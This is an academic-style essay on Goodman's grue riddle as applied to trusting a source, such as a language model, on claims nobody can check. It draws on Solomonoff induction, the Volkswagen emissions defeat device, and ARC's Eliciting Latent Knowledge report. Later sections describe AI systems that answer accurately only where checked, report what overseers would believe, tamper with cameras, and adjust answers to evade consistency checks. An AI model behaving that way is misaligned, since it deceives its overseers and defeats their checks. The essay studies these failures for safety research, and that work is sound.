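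A checker whose method covers only checkable claims is in the same position regarding the rest. Warren recognises that the requirement could also rule out ordinary conclusions about the remote past or distant places. One of his answers is that such conclusions are rarely pure inductions, because they also rest on an explanation of what we have observed. Geologists apply what they learn from present-day rivers to ancient ones because they know how water moves sand. To conclude from a source's accuracy on checked claims that it is also accurate on claims nobody can check, we would need an explanation of its accuracy that applies equally to both.

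### Dependence between beliefs

Freitag looks for the dependence among our beliefs instead of among facts. Suppose we draw 99 balls from an urn of 100 and find them all plastic, but know that the last ball is wooden. Each of the 99 is "plastic or blue". If we project this to the last ball, which is not plastic, we must conclude that it is blue, which is absurd. Freitag argues that we believe the 99 balls to be "plastic or blue" only because we believe them to be plastic, and we already know we cannot project "plastic" to the last ball.

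"Grue" has the same fault. We believe that the emeralds in our sample are grue only because we believe that they are green and in the sample, and we cannot project "in the sample" to emeralds outside it. We believe that they are green because we looked at them, and we would still believe this if we forgot that they were our sample.

Dorst, in *Bet Accepted* (2018), objects that this argument relies on unstated counterfactuals that a grue-speaker would dispute. Freitag replies in *Why Doxastic Dependence Defeats Grue* (2019) that Dorst confuses dependence between our beliefs with a belief that the corresponding facts depend on each other, and that we may have the first without the second.

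A proposal published in 2025 is also based on reasons for belief, but it tests what a hypothesis implies and sets no conditions on predicates. A birdwatcher might predict that she will see a black kite if and only if Senegal win their World Cup qualifier. If both happen, her prediction is correct, but it is still arbitrary because the evidence for the bird has nothing to do with the evidence for the match. On this account, a prediction of the form "P if and only if Q" is arbitrary when some of our evidence establishes P without Q and some establishes Q without P.

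"All emeralds are grue" implies that a green emerald exists if and only if an emerald observed before t exists. This prediction is arbitrary because the look of a stone establishes that it is a green emerald, while a calendar helps establish when someone observed it. "All emeralds are green" implies that a grue emerald exists if and only if an emerald observed before t exists. This prediction is not arbitrary, because nobody could show that an examined green stone was grue without evidence of the date. The test needs a special allowance for conjunctions, because it counts "all swans are white and two-legged" as arbitrary even though each half passes separately.

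Both accounts are harder to apply to claims than to emeralds. We learn that a claim is right by checking it. If a checker came to believe that a claim had been uncheckable all along, the checker could no longer believe that a check had shown it to be right. A check that provides evidence that a claim is right therefore also provides evidence that the claim is checkable.

A simple rival to the hypothesis that the source is accurate throughout is that it is right about every checkable claim and wrong about every other claim. This rival implies that the source has made a right claim if and only if it has made a checkable one. By the 2025 test, that implication is not arbitrary, because whatever establishes that the source has made a right claim also establishes that it has made a checkable one.

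Freitag's test would also block the projection of "right", which we wanted to keep, if our belief that the checked claims are right depends on our belief that they are checkable. It seems to, and we cannot extend the belief in checkability to uncheckable claims. Freitag answers a similar worry about "sampled" by saying that sampling may be how we came by a belief without being our reason for holding it. This reply is convincing for a stone that anyone can see is green, but less so for a claim that we no longer think anyone could have compared with the facts.

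### Random emeralds

The example of the 200 checks showed that any preference for accuracy throughout has to come from the prior probabilities. In the case of emeralds, Neth derives such a preference from two assumptions about the reasoner's probabilities. *Random sampling* means that every order of observing the stones is equally likely. *Observation-independence* means that learning which stones are green gives no information about the order in which they will be observed.

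Suppose that we will observe n emeralds one after another, and that k of them are green and the rest blue. The number of possible patterns of green and blue is

C(n,k) = n! / (k!(n−k)!).

Each pattern with k green stones can arise from k!(n−k)! different orders of the individual stones, because swapping two green stones, or two blue ones, doesn't change the pattern. All n! orders are equally probable, and they remain so when we learn which stones are green. Every pattern with k green stones therefore has the same probability. Statisticians call probabilities with this property *exchangeable*.

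Let "grue" mean green if among the first k stones and blue if among the others. "All emeralds are grue" then requires one pattern, in which all the green stones come first. Its prior probability cannot be higher than 1/C(n,k), and reaches that limit only if we are certain that exactly k stones are green. For k = 5, Neth gives the limit as 1/252 with ten emeralds, 1/15,504 with twenty and 1/2,118,760 with fifty. "All emeralds are green" has no such limit, because stones that are all green can form only one pattern, so its prior probability can be as high as 1.

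With four emeralds, for example, a reasoner might think that every number of green stones from none to four is equally likely. "All green" then has a prior of 1/5. "Two green and two blue" also has a prior of 1/5, but this is split equally among six possible orders, so the hypothesis that the first two are green and the last two blue has a prior of 1/30. After the first two stones are seen to be green, the probabilities of the two hypotheses rise to 3/5 and 1/10, and the odds between them are still six to one.

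A reasoner can accept exchangeability and still prefer "grue". With ten stones and k = 5, "all grue" is more probable than "all green" for anyone who thinks that exactly five stones being green is more than 252 times as probable as all ten being green. But this requires a strong opinion about how many stones are green, and few people have such an opinion about emeralds.

### The mirror-image argument

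A grue-speaker can try to reverse the argument. In grue terms, "all emeralds are green" means that the first k stones are grue and the rest are bleen. This is one of the C(n,k) ways to arrange k grue stones among n, so if our probabilities are exchangeable with respect to grue and bleen, "all green" is the hypothesis with the tiny prior.

Neth replies that random sampling gives us no reason to accept this second kind of exchangeability. Take two emeralds, and let "grue" mean green if observed first and blue if observed second, and "bleen" the reverse. The pattern "grue, then bleen" means that both stones are green, and "bleen, then grue" means that both are blue. Exchangeability for grue would therefore require us to consider two green stones and two blue stones equally probable. But someone who assigns a probability of 0.6 to two blue stones and 0.4 to two green ones can still draw the stones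 at random.

The same numbers show where the mirror-image argument goes wrong. If this person learns that stone *a* is green, it is still equally likely to come up first or second. If the person learns that *a* is grue, the probability that it comes up second rises to 0.6, because *a* is probably blue and a blue stone is grue only when it comes second. So learning whether a stone is grue gives information about when someone will observe it. This probabilistic dependence holds whichever words a language treats as basic.

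The independence has to hold for all the stones together, not just for each position separately. Suppose two stones are green and two are blue, in random order, and call a stone F if it comes first and is green, or comes later and is blue. The stone in each position has an even chance of being F. But if we learn that exactly one of the four is F, we know it is not the first, so F is not independent of order.

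A sceptic can still insist that grue is independent of the order of observation and green is not. Neth compares this to believing in magic, since a stone's colour would then be a clue to when a random draw will pick it. He does not claim to show what justifies our beliefs about independence, and allows that we may simply have them. This concession matters little for emeralds, because hardly anyone doubts that their colour is independent of the draw.

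### Checked claims and checkable claims

Neth's argument works well against the hypothesis that a source is accurate where *checked*, meaning that it is right about the claims someone checks and no better than chance about the rest. Suppose the source has answered 10,000 checkable questions, and a checker picks 200 at random and finds every answer right. If only half of the other 9,800 answers were right, 4,900 would be wrong, and the chance that a random draw of 200 would include none of them is less than one in 10^59.

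The checker has to draw the sample after the source has answered, or at least keep it secret until then. An auditor who announces which 200 invoices he will inspect learns much less about the others.

By contrast, the order of checking places no limit on the prior probability that a source is accurate only on checkable claims. Suppose a source makes ten claims and is right about exactly the five that are checkable. If all ten could be checked in any order, the pattern of five right claims followed by five wrong ones would have a prior of at most 1/252. But the uncheckable claims never come up for checking, so we have to place them last. That leaves 14,400 of the 3,628,800 possible orders, or one in 252, and all of them produce the pattern. The limit on its prior therefore rises from 1/252 to 1. The prior itself is the probability we initially gave to the source being right about exactly the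 checkable claims.

The audit therefore satisfies the assumption of random sampling for checkable claims but violates it for the source's claims as a whole. A checker can narrow the gap by sampling from all the claims before working out how to check each one. Suppose the checker draws 100 claims and, after hiring experts and spending a few months on the work, manages to check 90, of which 86 are right. Then between 86 and 96 of the 100 are right, depending on the remaining ten. Survey researchers use similar limits when some of the people they select do not answer. These limits are of little help if the ten unchecked claims are the ones the checker most needs to rely on.

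### What would have happened without the check

For uncheckable claims, independence has to come from something other than how claims are drawn for checking. We would need to establish that the source would still have got a checked claim right if that claim had been uncheckable.

Whether a source would still have been right about a claim if nobody could check it can depend on why the claim was uncheckable. Suppose that a language model correctly states the date of a baptism in 1790, having learned it from a transcript of the parish register, and that a historian checks the date in the archive. If the archive had refused the historian entry, the model would still have been right. If the register had burned in 1791, there would have been no record for the historian to check or for the model to learn from. It is then false that the model would still have been right, but this does not reflect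 a defect in the model, because the same document made the claim checkable and made the model right. Many claims are uncheckable because nobody recorded the facts, and a source's accuracy on them is not established by showing that its accuracy does not depend on who can access existing records.

Even the easier version of the counterfactual needs support. Warren answered Roskies that our theory of nature rules out emeralds that would have been blue if nobody had looked. We have no comparably strong theory that rules out sources whose accuracy depends on whether they might be checked. People often behave better under supervision, and engineers have built machines that do the same. Training could give a language model a similar tendency if it rewards answers only to the extent that someone can score them.

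### Cars that were clean when tested

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold about 480,000 diesel cars in the United States with engines that had passed the official test for nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. In this test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Software in the engine's computer detected the test from signs including the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

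"Clean" and "clean when tested" fitted the official record equally well, but only the second was true. Testing more cars would not have helped. Even if the agency had picked a thousand owners at random and tested their cars on rollers, every car could have passed, because the sample would have included only one way of driving.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars could meet the stricter American limit, and was not looking for fraud. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University, who fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit on the rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so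 road driving alone could not explain the difference.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars to update their software. California's regulator tested a repaired car on the road and found that its emissions were still too high. It then put the car back on the rollers but kept repeating one part of the official schedule, and emissions climbed as the run continued. The regulator refused to approve the 2016 models without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the software did. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

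In Jackson's terms, these cars would not have been clean if they had not been on the test, so the official results gave no support to expecting clean cars on the road. But his condition applies only to those who *know* the counterfactual, and before 2014 the regulators did not. They also met Freitag's standard, because their belief that the cars were clean rested on instrument readings and not on the fact that the cars were part of a sample. Conditions on what a reasoner believes can therefore make an inference reasonable even when its conclusion is false. The regulators had some grounds for suspicion, since seven makers of truck engines had settled similar charges in 1998.

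The software responded to signs of the official procedure, so it missed some cases where a car could be measured, such as on the road with instruments in the back. A checker can look for a similar gap in a source by asking questions that appear uncheckable but whose answers the checker knows. These could be about the contents of an unpublished letter, if the source has some other way to work them out. Answering 19 of 20 such yes/no questions correctly is nearly 20,000 times more likely for a source that is 95% accurate throughout than for one whose accuracy drops to 50% whenever a question looks uncheckable.

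The result would be much weaker evidence about a source that could recognise the trick, just as the road tests would have failed against software that detected the extra weight in the back. All 20 questions were in fact checkable, so the result is no evidence against the possibility that a source fails on uncheckable questions for some reason other than their appearance, such as the lack of any record to learn from.

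## Simplicity as a ground for preferring accuracy throughout

No check can rule out certain versions of the hypothesis that a source is accurate only where checkable, but many people would dismiss them as needlessly complicated. They would be applying Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. We can describe a source that is accurate throughout with one rate of accuracy, but for a source that is accurate only where checkable we need two rates and have to say which claims each applies to. If longer descriptions deserve lower prior probabilities, a checker has a reason to favour accuracy throughout before checking anything.

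### Ten extra bits

Algorithmic information theory gives this argument its most exact form. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a binary string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a universal computer, which is one that can run any program. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can print it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents Kolmogorov's definition as a way to address the subjectivity of choosing a description language.

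In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed turning program lengths into prior probabilities. If we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular program of length L is 2^−L. Solomonoff's prior for a string adds up these chances for all the programs that output it. Short programs contribute most, so the prior is roughly

P(x) ≈ 2^−K(x).

*Algorithmic Information Theory* explains that this combines Occam's razor with a principle credited to Epicurus, that we should keep every explanation that is consistent with the data. Complicated hypotheses get low but nonzero probabilities.

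Under the earlier hypothesis A, a source is right 95% of the time on all claims. Under C, it is equally accurate on checkable claims but right only 50% of the time on the rest. Suppose A takes L bits to state, and C takes the same L bits plus a ten-bit clause about uncheckable claims. The prior odds of A to C are then 2^−L to 2^−(L+10), or 1,024 to 1. No checked record changes these odds, and the expected accuracy on uncheckable claims is 0.95, compared with 0.84 at the 3 to 1 odds used earlier. With a clause of only five and a half bits, the expected accuracy would still be 0.94.

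Ten bits may be too few. A clause that short needs an existing word for "checkable". Spelling out which claims a certain person could check on a certain date, with the instruments and archives available, would take many more bits, and a clause of 100 bits would raise the odds favoring A over C above 10^30 to 1. However, many other hypotheses resemble C. Suppose 100 different ten-bit clauses are consistent with the record, and each makes the source's answer to a particular question no better than a coin toss. Together they have about a tenth of the weight of A, and the expected accuracy on that question falls to 0.91.

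### A language with "rebitrary" in it

The argument assumes that "reliable" is a basic word. If "rebitrary" (either checkable and reliable or uncheckable and arbitrary) is the basic word instead, then A needs the extra clause and the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of C.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes the same objection with computer programs. In Python, a loop that prints zeros forever is shorter than a program that prints ten zeros and then ones. On a "gruesome" universal computer, with different basic operations, the program for ten zeros followed by ones is shorter. So the shorter length in Python does not seem enough to explain why we should expect another zero after seeing ten.

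The usual defence is the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal programming languages P and Q, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c.

We can run a Q program in P by putting an interpreter for Q in front of it, which adds the interpreter's length to the program. We can run a P program in Q the same way. The length of either interpreter doesn't depend on the string being described, so it hardly matters for strings of many billions of bits. But an interpreter may take thousands of bits, and the descriptions of A and C differ by ten bits.

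Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that the order in which we choose the machines and the sequence also matters. If we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer stretches of a sequence, their complexities per bit converge, but if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the two complexities can differ by "literally anything".

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior also reply that the choice of language matters less as we observe more of a sequence, because any two such priors will almost surely come to agree. Neth objects that this doesn't tell us what to expect after a finite number of green emeralds. The reply is weaker still for sources, because the convergence theorem is about someone who keeps seeing the next item in the sequence, and a checker never sees the results for uncheckable claims. A checker who starts at 1,024 to 1 for A will always expect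 95% accuracy on those claims, and one who starts at 1,024 to 1 for C will always expect 50%.

Neth mainly argues that convergence fails for any prior we could actually use. No program can calculate Solomonoff's prior, so we would have to use a computable approximation. Each approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence that another may allow, so two approximations can disagree forever. Sterkenburg adds that every computable prediction method approximates Solomonoff's prior on some machine, so the advice to approximate it doesn't rule out any of these methods.

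Sterkenburg concludes that every usable learning method needs an inductive bias, something that makes it choose among solutions that fit its data equally well. Measures of simplicity don't remove this need. Ways of assigning description lengths correspond formally to probability distributions, with shorter descriptions getting higher probabilities. When we call C longer in some language, we are calling it less probable on the corresponding prior, and we still need a reason to adopt that prior.

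### Whether anything favours one language

Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, argues that the two vocabularies are rarely as symmetrical as Goodman's argument requires. Suppose that overnight every length and duration doubled and every mass halved. Leaving gravity aside, the laws of physics would keep the same form and constants, so no measurement could reveal the change. Norton treats the descriptions before and after the change as describing one world in different units. Similarly, if someone translated all of science into grue terms, "all emeralds are grue" would state the same fact in that science as "all emeralds are green" does in ours, and a theory of induction would give no reason to choose between them.

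When the translation covers only part of science, other facts can break the symmetry. For emeralds, Norton points out that gems of one type generally share physical properties, including colour, and that nothing similar holds for grue-like properties.

A and C differ on how many uncheckable claims are right, so they are not two descriptions of the same fact. Norton's argument therefore removes a general reason to think that no method of induction could favour A. But it doesn't supply a fact about sources comparable to the one about gems, and Norton treats finding such facts as part of the old problem of induction.

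Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, proves that if evidence ever objectively favours one hypothesis over another when the evidence and hypotheses are logically independent, the relation of evidential favouring must treat some properties differently from others. In such a case, a checked record might favour "the next uncheckable claim is right" over "the next uncheckable claim is wrong". If the relation treated all properties alike, the evidence would favour neither hypothesis whenever swapping predicates turned each hypothesis into the other and left the evidence unchanged. Titelbaum shows that we can construct an adequate language in which such a swap exists for any pair of hypotheses and any logically independent evidence, however extensive.

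Anyone who thinks the record favours A must therefore give some properties special treatment before looking at the record. Titelbaum argues that we can't learn from evidence which properties deserve this treatment, because that would itself require evidence to favour one hypothesis over another. If we add Norton's facts about gems to our evidence, the result applies to the larger body of evidence too. Even if some properties are natural, as Lewis thought, we face the same circle in finding out which. Titelbaum suggests that evidence favours hypotheses only relative to something about the reasoner. On this view, a preference for what is short in English shows which properties we already treat as special, but does not justify treating them that way.

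In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson distinguishes two kinds of difference in description length. Defining "green" in terms of "grue" adds to the length only once, because we can then use the word freely. Other differences grow with the size of the problem, and changing vocabulary doesn't remove them. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", which matters less as learning problems become more complicated. He accepts that vocabulary could still matter to a prediction about emeralds.

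The ten-bit clause is an overhead of this kind. Once a language has words for both "reliable" and "rebitrary", either hypothesis takes about one word to state. An efficient code would give the shorter word to whichever hypothesis is true of sources more often. Earlier, 18 of 20 comparable sources were as accurate on later-checked claims as on the rest. An efficient code based on the resulting probabilities would make A 2.7 bits shorter than C, which is another way of stating odds of about 6 to 1. The preference for A then comes from evidence about other sources, and simplicity adds no further support.

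Learning theory offers a defence of simplicity that doesn't rely on prior probabilities. At most 2^100 hypotheses can be stated in exactly 100 bits. Suppose one of them correctly predicts which of 1,500 randomly drawn claims are right. We can then be 99% confident that it will be correct about at least 95% of further claims drawn in the same way. A shorter length limit allows fewer hypotheses, so we need fewer claims for the same guarantee. Aaronson thinks the most serious drawback of such theorems is that later cases must come from the same distribution as the sample. He compares this to a student cramming for an exam by solving last year's problems. For a source that has been right on every check, the theorem gives the same guarantee to "right about everything" and "right about everything checkable", because the checker draws only checkable claims.

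### Tying simplicity to measurement

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, tries to prevent a change of vocabulary from altering the measure of simplicity. The paper begins with an extreme case of this problem. We can pack all the assumptions of any theory into a new symbol Ξ and write the theory as Ξ = 0, which makes every theory look equally short.

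Scorzato's remedy is to require every theory to include a list of the quantities taken as directly measurable. The result of a single direct measurement must have one unbroken range of error, so a thermometer can show 20 ± 1 °C, but not "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C". If someone measures the colour of an emerald close to the date in Goodman's definition, the clock may be too imprecise to show whether that date has passed. The result is then one continuous range in terms of colour and time, but it splits in two in terms of grue and bleen. A device that measured grue directly would have to be less precise or use a new physical quantity, which would add to the theory. Scorzato defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest formulation among those that are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision.

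One of Scorzato's examples resembles the problem of sources. A satirical conspiracy theory holds that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its supporters have to assume that people who say they have lived in Bielefeld always lie, while everyone else rarely does. They could shorten this by inventing the term "Ξ-people" for everyone else. But they could not replace "people" with "Ξ-people" throughout science, because surveys don't record whether each respondent has lived in Bielefeld.

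The word "rebitrary" has the same disadvantage. If we find an undated forecast that turned out to be right, we can't tell whether anyone could have checked it when the source made it. To use "rebitrary" in place of "reliable", we would need a record of who could check what, and when. Scorzato's measure therefore gives a reason to count C as more complex even in a language that has "rebitrary" as a basic word, which the invariance theorem cannot do.

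However, Scorzato aims only to describe how scientists choose between theories, and explicitly does not try to show that the theories they choose are likely to be true. A checker deciding how far to trust an uncheckable claim therefore cannot get odds of 1,024 to 1 from this measure.

### A short description of a large program

All these arguments concern the length of our description of a source, not the length of the program it runs. "Right about everything" is only three words, but a program that is right about everything has to contain the facts or some way of working them out.

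Suppose there are 10 million yes/no questions with unrelated answers, half of them checkable. A program that is right about 95% of such questions needs at least

1 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.71 bits

for each question, or 7.1 million bits in all. A program that is this accurate only on the checkable half can manage with about 3.6 million. It doesn't need a test for checkability either. A single lookup procedure can return good answers to the questions it was built from and meaningless answers to all others. The clause that made our description of C longer need not correspond to anything in the program.

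If we applied the 2^−length prior to programs, the odds would favour C by a factor of about 2 to the power of 3.6 million. Changing the language would hardly help A, because the difference in program length grows with the number of questions and, with enough of them, exceeds the constant in the invariance theorem for any two languages chosen in advance.

A learner needs more than memory to be accurate throughout. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) studies the recall of unrelated facts. It distinguishes errors on facts that a learner has seen but lacks the memory to store from guesses about facts it has never seen. More memory reduces only the first kind of error.

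A source with limited memory may also do best to sound equally confident about facts and falsehoods. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a source that stores facts scattered among a far larger number of plausible statements and gives each statement a confidence score. They prove that the memory needed per fact depends on how much the scores for facts differ from those for falsehoods. If the source accepts every fact and a fraction ε of the falsehoods, it needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Suppose a million of a trillion statements are facts. With 10 million bits, the source will accept about a billion falsehoods. With 20 million, it will still accept about a million, as many as there are facts.

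Guo and Li also work out the best use of a fixed amount of memory under a standard penalty for misplaced confidence. The source should recall every fact and give some falsehoods exactly the same confidence, rather than forget facts or express doubt. They found this tendency in experiments with small networks trained on random strings and with existing language models trained further on made-up identifiers and real book numbers.

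The comparison reverses when answers follow from a rule. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers below a million has a trillion entries. A procedure for adding takes a few lines and also works for numbers too long for anyone to check by hand. Making the procedure fail on those numbers would take an extra instruction. Most subjects lie somewhere between arithmetic and a list of unrelated facts.

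A source can also keep its facts outside its program. Guo and Li note that memory stops being the limiting factor when a model can consult external documents. A small program with access to a closed archive could be accurate about claims that an outsider cannot check, although the archive would not help with facts that nobody recorded.

Program length is relevant to a checker only if the process that produced the source made short programs more likely. Training may do this through complexity penalties or a bias in the network itself. But a bias towards short programs is different from a bias towards sources that we can describe briefly.

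### Which failures simplicity counts against

Describing a source that gives arbitrary answers to uncheckable questions takes an extra clause in ordinary language, though not in every language. Whether its program is larger than an accurate source's depends on the subject. In a subject like arithmetic, the program needs an extra instruction. But when the answers are unrelated facts, the program is smaller than an accurate one, so simplicity favours the source that gives arbitrary answers.

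A human simulator, a source whose answers match what the checker would believe, follows one rule for all claims. "Its answers match what the checker would believe" is hardly longer than "its answers match the facts", and neither description mentions checkability. Preferring short descriptions therefore does little to exclude a human simulator. Whether its program is larger than an accurate source's depends on whether the checker's beliefs take more memory to store than the facts.

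Simplicity counts most clearly against deliberate falsehood. On yes/no questions, a source that is wrong 95% of the time needs as much information as one that is right 95% of the time. A source that tells the truth about checkable claims and lies about the rest needs the same information plus a way of deciding when to lie, so it is more complex than an accurate source in both senses. But the difference may be only a few bits, and a source that already plans ahead to reach a goal may not need a separate rule for lying, because it could work out when a lie would help from what it knows about the people who check its claims.

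## The source that reports what a checker would believe

The people who grade a language model's answers can only compare them with their own beliefs, so training could easily produce a human simulator, a source that says whatever its checkers would believe.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave this problem its best-known form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. They wanted a way to train a model to report facts that it uses in its predictions but that people cannot see.

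### A diamond and a camera

Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI system does. One part of the system, the *predictor*, uses what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system looks for actions whose videos would get high ratings.

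Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the predicted video would still look good. Yet the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the network that has access to the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Nobody can supply correct answers about plans that nobody understands, so the developers train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in hard ones.

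To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each use a Bayesian network, a set of variables connected by probabilities. The human's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, which could be "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A *direct translator* finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and reports the matching human value. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If a robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

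In the training cases people can tell what happened, so both reporters give the right answer every time. Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels people gave, and both reporters have the same loss. More training cases of the same kind would not change that.

One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. An operator could secretly tamper with the vault and then label the case. Suppose a human might think of a hundred software flaws. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets this case wrong. A reporter that considers all hundred flaws and then answers as a human would gets it right, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

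AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but Christiano and colleagues think a model might learn some regularities in training with far less computation than assistants would need to explain them. What they call a human simulator may therefore imitate the best-informed person that the available computing power could produce, not just an ordinary observer.

### Mistakes in the labels

If the people who write the labels make mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does. When a fake diamond fools the labeller, the simulator's answer matches the label and the translator's does not. Suppose one hypothesis is that labels follow the facts, the other is that they follow what the labeller would believe, and we allow each a 5% rate of exceptions. Each such mistake then favours the second hypothesis by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. Ten of them favour it by about 6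 trillion to 1.

Checkers make mistakes too, so a checked record can be suspiciously clean. If they wrongly reject 1% of true answers, a source that is always right has only about a 0.7% chance of passing all 500 of 500 checks. A source that could predict the checkers' mistakes would pass them all every time, so a spotless record favours the simulator over the accurate source by about 150 to 1.

This applies only to mistakes that a model can predict, since no simulator could reproduce random ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that language models may correct some errors in their training feedback but tend to learn systematic ones, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user.

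Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage from label errors. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, train a second AI to point out how the labeller might be wrong, or re-examine the few labels that most influence the reporter. But Christiano and colleagues spend little time on label errors, because the two reporters would score equally well even if every label were correct. A training method that favoured the translator when the labels were perfect would also tolerate a few mistakes.

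### Why the simulator can be the smaller program

Because the reporters behave the same way on the training cases, Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty based on how a reporter works. Training would minimise the loss plus the penalty, so if two reporters had equal losses, it would select the one with the smaller penalty.

They first consider penalizing complexity. The earlier comparison of program sizes assumed that an accurate source had to store the facts. The translator doesn't have to, because the predictor already represents them. The translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's variables to human concepts, whereas the simulator needs a model of everything the human believes about the world and how they draw conclusions. A penalty on length therefore seems to favour the translator.

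But the dictionary can get longer as the predictor's model of the world becomes more complex, while the simulator's length depends only on the human's model. If the predictor describes a room in terms of fundamental physical fields, the dictionary may have to build up from fields to atoms, molecules and solid bodies before it can be used to count the people present. Christiano and colleagues think this translation may already be quite complex for existing neural networks.

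They work through a case based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they explain what they see with a few kinds of object, such as one that drifts diagonally. To report on these objects, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind, while the simulator has to store only the behavior that humans can see.

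Suppose the human model takes a million bits and includes 50 kinds of object. If each object is a pattern of 1,000 cells with no shorter description, the dictionary takes 50,000 bits and the translator is much smaller than the simulator. If each pattern has 100,000 cells, the dictionary takes 5 million bits. The human model may be hardly any larger, because a large object's diagonal drift can be as simple to describe as a small one's. A complexity penalty would then select the simulator.

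The simulator might not need its own model of the human. People affect what cameras show, so a good predictor may already model how they think, and the simulator could reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues leave this possibility aside because the simulator can be the smaller program even without such reuse.

### Penalties on time and on late information

A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The simulator has to reason through the whole scene as a human would, even to answer one question, while the translator can look up conclusions the predictor has already reached.

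However, if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, the translator may have to look up a great many of them to answer a single question. The simulator needs little computation as long as the training questions are easy for a human-like reasoner. Harder questions help only if the translator can still answer them, and both reporters may fail on a question about an encrypted message, for instance. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of questions would make translation the faster method, and they thought this approach more promising than those they had considered earlier.

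*Musings on the Speed Prior* gives a reason for doubt. When programs are judged only on speed, the winner is often a table of memorised answers, which is useless for new questions. Preventing this requires penalising length as well, but then the translator may lose because its dictionary is long. The essay leaves open whether counting a program's logic gates, which limits both length and computation, would balance the two correctly.

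The two reporters also need different information from the predictor. The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, but the translator needs only the diamond's location, which is available earlier. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on late stages of the calculation.

Christiano and colleagues answer with the example of a careful robber, who rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens and only then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor's calculations already determine what the owner will believe, but not where the diamond will be. A reporter that saves time by answering as soon as either is determined will say that the diamond is safe before the robber has decided.

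### Tests with other predictors and other questions

The translator works only with a predictor whose variables mean what its dictionary says, while the simulator works with any predictor that produces a video. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising a reporter for working with many different predictors. The Astral Codex Ten post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares this to testing a suspect translator of Chinese with a recording in Japanese, which will baffle an honest translator but won't stop a fraud from carrying on as fluently as before.

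A fraud who can recognise Chinese can pass this test by talking nonsense whenever the recording is in another language. A simulator can likewise check that it has the expected predictor and give absurd answers if it doesn't. This requires storing a description of the predictor, which may be short even if the predictor is enormous, just as a few physical laws can govern a vast number of atoms. Christiano and colleagues still see promise in this penalty when the predictor is much more complex than the reporter, which they think is typical.

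The last penalty in this series is for answers that are inconsistent across situations. Suppose the vault's actions include an odd pattern of memory access that often leads to tampering. When the pattern occurs, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber, so the diamond has about a 50% chance of looking safe. People don't know what the pattern means and give each of these two explanations a 1% chance.

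When the diamond looks safe, the simulator therefore treats the two explanations as equally likely. Over many such cases, it gives tampering and a successful defence a probability of 25% each, but gives almost no probability to both together. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about 6% of the time. Someone who compared many answers could notice this strange pattern, which would be weaker in the translator's answers.

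A more elaborate simulator could find such patterns and adjust its answers to hide them. It would need information about where human expectations go wrong, but a model only twice the size of the human's might be enough. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. Goodman's riddle supports their suspicion, since the predictions of someone who projects "grue" are consistent with each other. But the riddle does not show that cheating would be easier than translating, and Christiano and colleagues say their own argument is far from conclusive.

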